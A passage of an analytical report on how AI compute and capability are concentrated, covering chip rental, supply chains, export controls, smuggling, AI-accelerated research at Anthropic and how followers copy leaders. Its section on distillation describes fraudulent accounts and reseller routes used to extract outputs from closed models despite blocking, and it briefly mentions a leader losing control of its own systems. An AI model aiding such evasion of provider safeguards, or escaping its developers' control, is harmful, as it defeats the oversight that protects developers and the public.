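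Renting chips makes AI developers less secure, because a cloud company can raise the price or give the chips to another customer when a contract ends. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Google also competes with Anthropic while supplying it with compute. In response, both big developers that rent have signed with several cloud companies, so no single one could easily shut either of them down.

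Renting also lets the ranking of AI developers change quickly. A developer with fast-growing revenue can take over a finished data centre within months, as Anthropic did, without first raising the money to build one. Ownership may therefore stay with the same five companies for years while the leading developers change. Renting also means that a government seeking to influence AI development has fewer firms to deal with, because it can reach developers through the companies that own the data centres.

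The tenants' share of compute is rising. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the total and keep growing a third faster than it does. They reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch doubts that such growth could last without an economic transformation, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 percent of the world's output.

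### Why so few can build

A large data centre costs more than most companies and many governments can spend. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, the first AI building opened in June 2025, and the site reached its present size in August 2026. It has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has more than a million H100-equivalents.

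The cost of building a leading AI supercomputer keeps rising. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that, if the trends up to 2025 continued, the leading machine of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Nine gigawatts is nearly five times the power capacity of all the data centres OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025.

Weaker chips need more electricity for the same compute. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, not counting cooling, while Epoch's figures for OpenAI imply about 1.1 kilowatts. A country with older chips must therefore find roughly twice as much electricity, as well as more buildings and cables.

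Even a buyer with money and power depends on a short chain of suppliers. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the finest patterns. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to produce most of the advanced AI processors. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The three components Epoch AI tracks as critical are TSMC's advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC's packaging, which joins the processor and memory.

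A shortage at any one of these steps limits the whole output. CNAS (2026) reported in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on new data centres, and that manufacturers need years to add capacity. AI developers now face a severe version of the convex costs in Papazyan's model, because manufacturers cannot supply many more chips for a year or two at any price. Buyers that have already reserved supply keep it. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, for instance, takes about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

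### What export controls block

The United States uses this supply chain to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of these chips to China, and a year later it closed some of the gaps in the rules. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Separate rules restrict the sale of advanced lithography machines to make it harder for China to produce the chips itself.

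According to Epoch AI, these restrictions limit both the quality and the number of Huawei's chips. Huawei's manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines. This is slower and more expensive, and SMIC still fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Huawei's best chip of 2026 is roughly half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei is also short of memory. It will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are also much weaker, the totals come to 880,000 and 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. Nvidia's 2026 output exceeds all the AI compute sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

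Even the 4 percent depends on foreign parts. Before the memory controls took effect, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei will probably use up the last of them in 2026. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Most of the others use either stockpiled memory or a slower kind that suits fewer tasks.

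If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, the gap would look like this:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per unit of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. China is catching up quickly in memory, and its main producer plans within three years to increase the wafers it devotes to this type twentyfold. Over the same period, China falls further behind in processors because Nvidia gains access to better manufacturing and SMIC does not. Huawei's output would still be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. With very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make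 in 2028.

These forecasts rely on analysts' figures for factories, some of which do not yet exist, and Huawei is not China's only chip designer. The forecasts also use H100-equivalents, which measure peak arithmetic speed, but answering users' questions often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory. Huawei's share in 2028 would be about 3 percent instead of 1 if measured by memory speed, but none of these corrections comes close to closing the gap.

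### Smuggling and renting abroad

Chinese buyers can evade the export controls with smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated this number in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also estimated how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how much each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The two results overlap, but both are uncertain. For the first, Epoch assumed that roughly a quarter of diverted chips are detected, a rate it borrowed partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Courts have not yet ruled on most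 of the allegations, including the largest, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

Trade statistics suggest the same. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. On a smaller scale, the research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips through uncredentialed companies, with the chips bundled into much larger contracts.

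Smuggling is very important to China, since 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of all its compute, but it has little effect on the world distribution. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories. Even if smugglers added the full 1.6 million, China's total would be 2.8 million, or 14 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide.

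Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggling. Statistics by location would list most of that rented compute under Malaysia or its neighbours.

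A rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), whereas training a leading model takes tens of thousands. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers with American headquarters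 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In those five countries, the rule therefore favours the companies that already own most of the world's compute.

Much depends on enforcement. An exporter has to find out who ultimately owns its customer's customers, and a Chinese company can hide behind intermediaries.

### The H200, which both governments restrict

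American limits on chip exports have loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026 Washington began to consider individual applications to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip two generations behind the company's best. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as a shift from strict exclusion to managed access. Sellers had to certify that exports would not delay American orders, and shipments to China could not exceed half the equivalent shipments to American users. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists further conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a 25 percent tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China.

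In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November the company announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

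By then the Chinese government was also refusing to approve large-scale imports, which left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carried reporting by Reuters. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. So the chips in Hong Kong had nearly as much compute as all those smuggled into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate, and about two thirds as much as Huawei's output for 2026.

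### What could spread compute more widely

Three developments might disperse compute. The furthest along is the rise of custom chips, such as Google's TPU, which large users design for themselves instead of buying Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year. Nvidia's chips now account for a little over 60 percent of total compute, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest.

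This weakens Nvidia but does little for anyone outside the existing group. Google and Amazon are already among the five largest owners of AI compute, and their chips compete with Nvidia's for the same scarce memory and manufacturing. Anthropic's reported plan to buy a large number of TPUs would change more, because Anthropic would then own compute rather than only rent it.

Governments and investors in the Gulf and Europe also want data centres on their own soil, but all countries other than the United States and China share only the remaining 18 percent of compute. In April 2026, Epoch thought that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The effective number of countries cannot reach 3 unless the American share falls from 72 to about 57 percent, so new sites abroad would have to draw a great deal of compute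 away from the United States to change the overall distribution much. Many of the new sites may also have American owners, in which case ownership would stay concentrated in the United States even as the compute itself spread. The host country could still tax a site, regulate it or, in a crisis, switch it off.

China replacing foreign chips with its own would matter more for a balance between states than any other development. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard unit links 72. This comparison makes Huawei's system look better than it is, because any two chips in Nvidia's unit can exchange data at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's cannot. Huawei's software is also a weakness. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed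 to complete the run and went back to Nvidia.

### Do the controls preserve a lead or build a rival?

Supporters of the controls point to the size of the gap. IFP estimated that if Washington banned all exports of AI chips to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China. Because some smuggling is likely, that figure is best read as an upper limit on what controls could achieve. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of a recent Nvidia chip, the American advantage would shrink dramatically, and Chinese developers could build supercomputers as powerful as American ones for about 20 percent more money. Chip factories are running at full capacity, so a chip sold to China usually means one fewer for another buyer.

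Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chip makers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. He had a commercial interest in this argument, but Epoch AI, which sells no chips, describes how it could happen. Developers who cannot get Nvidia chips might use Huawei's despite their faults and help to fix them, much as American developers did for Nvidia. Better Huawei chips would then attract more developers. Epoch says this process has barely begun and Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's. A home market closed to American chip makers can also give Huawei the kind of independent income that, in the contest models, moves a weaker side back towards equality.

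Huawei can spend that income on engineers, software and larger systems, but it cannot buy the lithography machines needed to make better processors. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, where they can get them, for at least the next few years.

The evidence so far suggests that the controls have preserved the American lead in compute and will probably continue to do so until about 2030. It is harder to judge whether they have also brought Chinese self-sufficiency closer, because nobody knows how much China would have invested without them. Beijing's treatment of the H200 is evidence against the idea that selling chips would keep China dependent. Beijing had already restricted imports of the H20, an earlier chip designed for the Chinese market, after Washington allowed sales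 to resume in 2025. But it may have turned American chips away because Washington had cut off the supply before and could do so again. If so, the controls helped create the policy of self-sufficiency, and lifting them now would not undo it.

The two sides also disagree partly because they have different dates in mind. A lead that lasts until 2030 matters a great deal if AI systems become decisive for military or economic power before then, but much less if that happens in 2040, when China may have a complete chip industry of its own. The lead also matters less if rivals can copy the models and methods developed with the extra compute.

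## Whether an AI lead grows or is copied away

A lead in AI can grow by itself because a better model earns more money, which buys more compute for the next one, and can also help its developer do research faster. But once a model is on sale, rivals can study and imitate it. The balance between growth and copying partly determines whether America's large share of compute becomes a lasting lead in capability, and whether any one company can stay ahead.

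### Two loops inside a company

A company's AI lead could bring in revenue that it uses to extend the lead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company speeds up. If the loop between revenue and lead alone determined growth, OpenAI should have pulled away from Anthropic, but Anthropic, the smaller company, grew faster.

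One reason may be that a developer can spend more than its current revenue. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most of the money comes from investors, who pay for what a company might earn later. A challenger can therefore buy compute before it has the customers to pay for it.

In the other loop, AI helps with the research that improves it. Much of that research is writing code and running experiments, and AI now does a good deal of both. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating even if a developer adds no researchers or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

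Suppose a developer's new model scores one point higher than its last. The new model makes research more productive, and researchers then find ways to train a model of the same quality with less compute. Judging by past growth rates, a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises this training efficiency by 1 percent, which adds about 0.065 points to the next model's score. So if the extra point makes research 15 percent more productive, it yields 15 × 0.065, or about one further point, and the acceleration can sustain itself.

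The current figure seems to be lower, at about 9 percent per index point. Anthropic's engineers said that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had added since February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit. They think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure even lower.

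A loop below the threshold still magnifies a lead. At 9 percent, each point gained leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to a smaller gain, and so on. In the long run, an outside push such as hiring more researchers therefore has slightly more than double its direct effect. The lead grows and then settles, much as it did in the contest models when decisiveness was low. The calculation leaves out the revenue loop, which would lower the threshold, and it averages over a period when AI was becoming more useful for research. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

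### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, which mostly assisted human researchers rather than replacing them.

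Anthropic's own estimates had been rising too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document it published with Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. In August, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research, up from close to zero in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. By "leading" Anthropic means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising.

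The doubling is roughly what a loop of 9 percent would produce, but both numbers are so uncertain that the match proves little. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the improvement in other work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could give others a road map for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions make the findings hard to check and show a leader deliberately slowing the spread of its methods.

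Employees' impressions are much higher. In informal polls, they said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said of an earlier model a few months before. Five successive gains of 15 percent make a doubling, so the loop would be over the 15 percent threshold if the two models were less than five index points apart. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing.

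Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this increase that coding tools had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

How much this help concentrates power depends on how much of it rivals can get. Anyone can rent a released model, and a competitor's engineers can write code with it if its terms of use allow that. The leader keeps only the difference between its best internal model and the best model it sells. That difference was substantial in 2026, because the models behind Anthropic's recent speed-up had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown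 calls, research group says* reported METR's view that the company's public risk report of August had understated the pace of development. Outsiders can therefore misjudge a leader's position by several months.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He calls his conclusions speculative.

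Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. AGI could alter this because it would let a country turn output into more labour, by building computers and robots that do the work of people. The extra labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour, and growth itself would speed up. Davidson represents this with the equation

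Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets the speed. Under this equation a country's growth rate is always k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. With k at 0.01 and two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, the gap develops like this:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
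| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The follower nearly doubles its output but ends up with less than 2 percent of the total. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it must break down before then. But the argument only requires growth to keep accelerating until the gap is very large. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to raise growth this much.

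The equation leaves out trade. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single large economy, so if the United States produced 25 percent of world output and cut itself off, the other 75 percent would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce just over 70 percent of the world's output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

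However, a bare majority would take a long time to matter. By the same equation, a bloc that starts with 51 percent must increase its output 196-fold to reach 90 percent, while one that starts with 70 percent needs only a sixfold increase. Either the American lead in AI would have to make the United States alone far larger than the bloc is now with its allies, or growth would have to continue for a very long time.

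Davidson then considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. For example, the United States could not make advanced chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. He replies that if a sudden halt to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have its majority. He adds that the leader could threaten a halt to bargain for favourable terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. The first reply assumes that the leader would lose no larger a share of its output than the others. If a country with 60 percent of world output fell to a third of its former level while the rest fell only to half, the two sides would produce the same amount. A lead that depends on imported chips seems especially vulnerable to such an uneven loss.

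He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt what others had already invented. AI has followed the same pattern. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. Rivals can also copy technology by hiring spies or taking apart a robot they have bought.

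Competition inside the leading country would help other countries. American AI companies would want to sell to Germany, for example, because it has the factories and skilled workers that AI needs to produce physical goods. They would compete for German customers, the new machines would be in Germany, and the next generation of machines would probably start there too. The US government could ban the sales, but American companies would then lose much of their revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks a country could stop enough of this diffusion only with a large and well-coordinated effort.

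Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees. Spies, departing employees and engineers who take products apart all work at human speed. He argues that if AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, its secrets would be out of date by the time anyone had copied them. Few or no people would know anything worth stealing, because AI systems would do the research.

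Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as well, and that a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. Both points depend on how good the follower's AI is. If Germany can rent AI nearly as good as America's, it can copy nearly as fast as America invents. If one country has far better AI and doesn't let others use it, Kokotajlo's argument is much stronger. Davidson conceded that a six-month gap could be very large during such a burst of progress. But he expected the burst to end years before the slower work of building factories and robots was finished, which would give the others time to recover.

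Davidson's last objection is that a bloc formed to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent that could be used against its own members. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing prevents 26 of those 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc that shares an ideology, such as democracy, or a single country whose government can prevent a group from breaking away.

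He concludes that a leading country, or more likely a bloc of the United States and its allies, could outgrow the rest if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading, perhaps by extending today's chip controls. He is unsure whether anyone will. If growth later slows as technology reaches its limits, followers could still catch up, unless the leader has already claimed resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes.

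Outgrowing the rest of the world would be harder for a single company. In Davidson's example, a company gains a monopoly on advanced AI, acquires $1 trillion worth of machines and factories, and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year instead, overtaking the rest of the world would take more than eight years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. Davidson calls success unlikely but surprisingly plausible, and he later became less sceptical about very fast doubling.

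### Learning from the leader's answers

Followers are currently close behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. An open-weight model has published weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify it.

The real lead is probably longer than the measured one. Comparisons of released models leave out the months when a leader uses its newest model internally before release, and a follower may train its model to do well on published tests without matching the leader's model in everyday work. Even so, a lead of four or even eight months is much shorter than the years of technical monopoly a leader might have expected.

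A follower can learn from a better model even when that model's weights are secret. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

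In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and called distillation the core of how they develop AI. The agencies described resellers that hide where a request comes from, and systems that switch to another route when an American company blocks one. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, saying it left out the value of the data the company had taken.

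The accusations are plausible, but some of the dates conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But by their own account R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or they may have combined several episodes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also noted that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation.

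Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much they gained. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains substantial but said his company could not quantify them exactly. He added that advanced chips still matter a great deal. Distillation helps mostly with the later stage of training, when developers refine a model's reasoning and tool use.

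China's government rejects the charges, and American companies have evidently done similar things. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relayed a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, had used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* noted that many people accuse the American developers themselves of training on material without permission.

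Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so distillation can spread a capability in two steps. A Chinese developer trains its model on the outputs of a closed American one and publishes the weights. A company in Brazil or an armed group in a war zone can then download that model without copying anything from the Americans directly.

The leader cannot easily stop others from copying its model without hurting itself. It can refuse to sell its best model, but then it loses the revenue that pays for compute. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, but honest customers who were wrongly suspected would get altered answers too. Some developers have also bought records of other people's conversations with American models, which a company cannot detect by monitoring its users' accounts.

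Distillation alone leaves the follower behind, because the follower needs a better model to learn from. Stealing the weights could close the whole gap at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a scale of five security levels, on which only the highest protects a developer against a powerful state's most determined operations. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that reaching level four or five would take more than a few months. A thief would still need chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it, which limits how far theft can equalise power between states while compute stays as concentrated as it is now.

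Knowledge also spreads through people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that researchers still move between leading companies and even between countries. An engineer who changes jobs still knows which ideas worked and which wasted months of effort, although the former employer keeps its data centres.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10 percent of its 2024 research compute on the final training of models. The other 90 percent went to experiments and to training that never led to a public product. A follower that knows the right method can skip many of those experiments, so it may match a model with far less compute than the leader used to develop it.

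### Cheaper training helps both sides

A follower gains from better training methods even without copying anyone. According to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to a third or less of the previous year's level, and one estimate puts it as low as a tenth. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would therefore match the leader's present model in about two years at the slower rate, or one year at the faster rate.

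Neither rate explains a four-month lag. A threefold yearly gain cuts the compute needed by about 30 percent in four months, so efficiency alone would let a follower catch up in that time only if it already had about 70 percent of the leader's training compute. Developers that catch up with much less must be saving compute in other ways, by distilling, using published methods, or concentrating their compute on a few models.

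In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two effects of using compute more efficiently. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that each actor, including the leader, can reach a higher level with the same amount of compute.

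Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, and a new method makes every unit ten times as productive. The follower can now train the model that only the leader could train before, which is the access effect. But the leader can now train a model that would have taken 1,000 units under the old method, so the follower is still behind by a factor of ten.

Which effect matters more depends on the use. Some tasks have a fixed standard, such as recognising a tank in a video image. Once cheap AI meets that standard, many actors can do the task and a better model adds little, so capability disperses. Other tasks are contests, such as searching for flaws in a network that other AI systems are defending. A model that was excellent last year may lose to this year's defender, so greater efficiency can spread a given model to everyone without making the contest more equal.

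Efficiency gains may even favour whoever has the most compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found the main stage of training became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. At those rates, after three years a small developer's compute would go 3.4 times as far and a large developer's 15.6 times as far, so a tenfold gap in chips would have the effect of a 46-fold gap. A developer big enough to use some of the large-scale methods would fall less far behind.

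They also give an extreme case, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A is 100, a leader with 100 units of compute reaches a capability of 10,000 and a follower with 10 units reaches 100. Stealing better methods would not help the follower, because it lacks the compute to make full use of the methods it already has. Reality is surely less extreme, but if progress is at all like this, chip controls preserve a lead more than secrecy does, and followers copy most successfully where large-scale training matters least.

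### Invention and adoption

A country may also gain more from using good models widely than from having the best one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that historians have paid too much attention to which country invented a technology or dominated a new industry. He says general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers change the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy, which usually takes decades, and that the country that gains most is the one that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers to use the technology.

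In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, then the most scientifically advanced industry, but the United States became the largest industrial power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, which had many mechanical engineers to install them. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, but American businesses adopted computers more widely. Ding has few cases, and the United States had other advantages in both, including a very large home market. His theory still explains why leadership in the most advanced industry did not bring leadership overall, which an account based on invention alone cannot explain.

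AI's effect on the economy so far is closer to Ding's slow diffusion than to Davidson's accelerating growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the research loop might accelerate only narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check answers. A company could then pull far ahead on the index while the economy barely changed.

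If Ding is right, a country four months behind in models but several years ahead in using them could gain more than the country that developed them. Open-weight models make this easier, because a factory or an army can adapt them without depending on a foreign supplier. In Davidson's terms, having the best AI would not bring the United States to half of world output unless American firms also used it much more than firms elsewhere did.

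The history may be a poor guide if AI can handle its own adoption. Electricity spread slowly in part because owners had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. An AI system that can rewrite a firm's software and train its staff would remove some of that delay, but not the time needed to build machines or change laws.

### What four months are worth

The value of a lead depends on how much changes before the follower arrives. Suppose two economies grow along the same path, but one is four months further along:

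| Time in which output doubles | Leader's output compared with follower's |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.8 percent larger |
| 1 year | 26 percent larger |
| 3 months | 2.5 times as large |
| 1 month | 16 times as large |

The first row is close to the recent past, when a four-month lead made almost no difference to a country's power. The second row matches Davidson's estimate of how fast physical capital would double soon after AGI. An advantage of 26 percent would matter in a war of attrition, but it would hardly let one country rule the others. Only the advantage in the last row looks like dominance, and it requires factories that copy themselves every month.

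Research could progress faster than manufacturing. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, a four-month lead amounts to about eight months of progress at the earlier rate. At a hundred times the earlier rate, it would amount to 33 years. If copying also became a hundred times faster, the follower would need little more than a day to do what once took four months, and the lead would be worth no more than before. But if half of the copying time goes on steps that AI can't shorten, such as delivering equipment, the lag would fall only to two months, which would amount to nearly 17 years of progress at the earlier rate. Kokotajlo is therefore right that a short lead could become enormous if the follower has even one slow step that the leader has avoided.

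An actor may need a large lead in AI to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any level of AI would let an actor defeat everyone just one level below. An actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also point out that very fast progress makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case the leader wouldn't benefit from its lead.

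A leader can also give up some of its lead to protect the rest. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that in late November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, partly to guard its weights better. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead. Theft of the weights could wipe out the whole lead, at least against a rival with the chips to run the model and the skill to improve it, so the delay may save more of the lead than it uses up.

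## Who can build and use autonomous weapons

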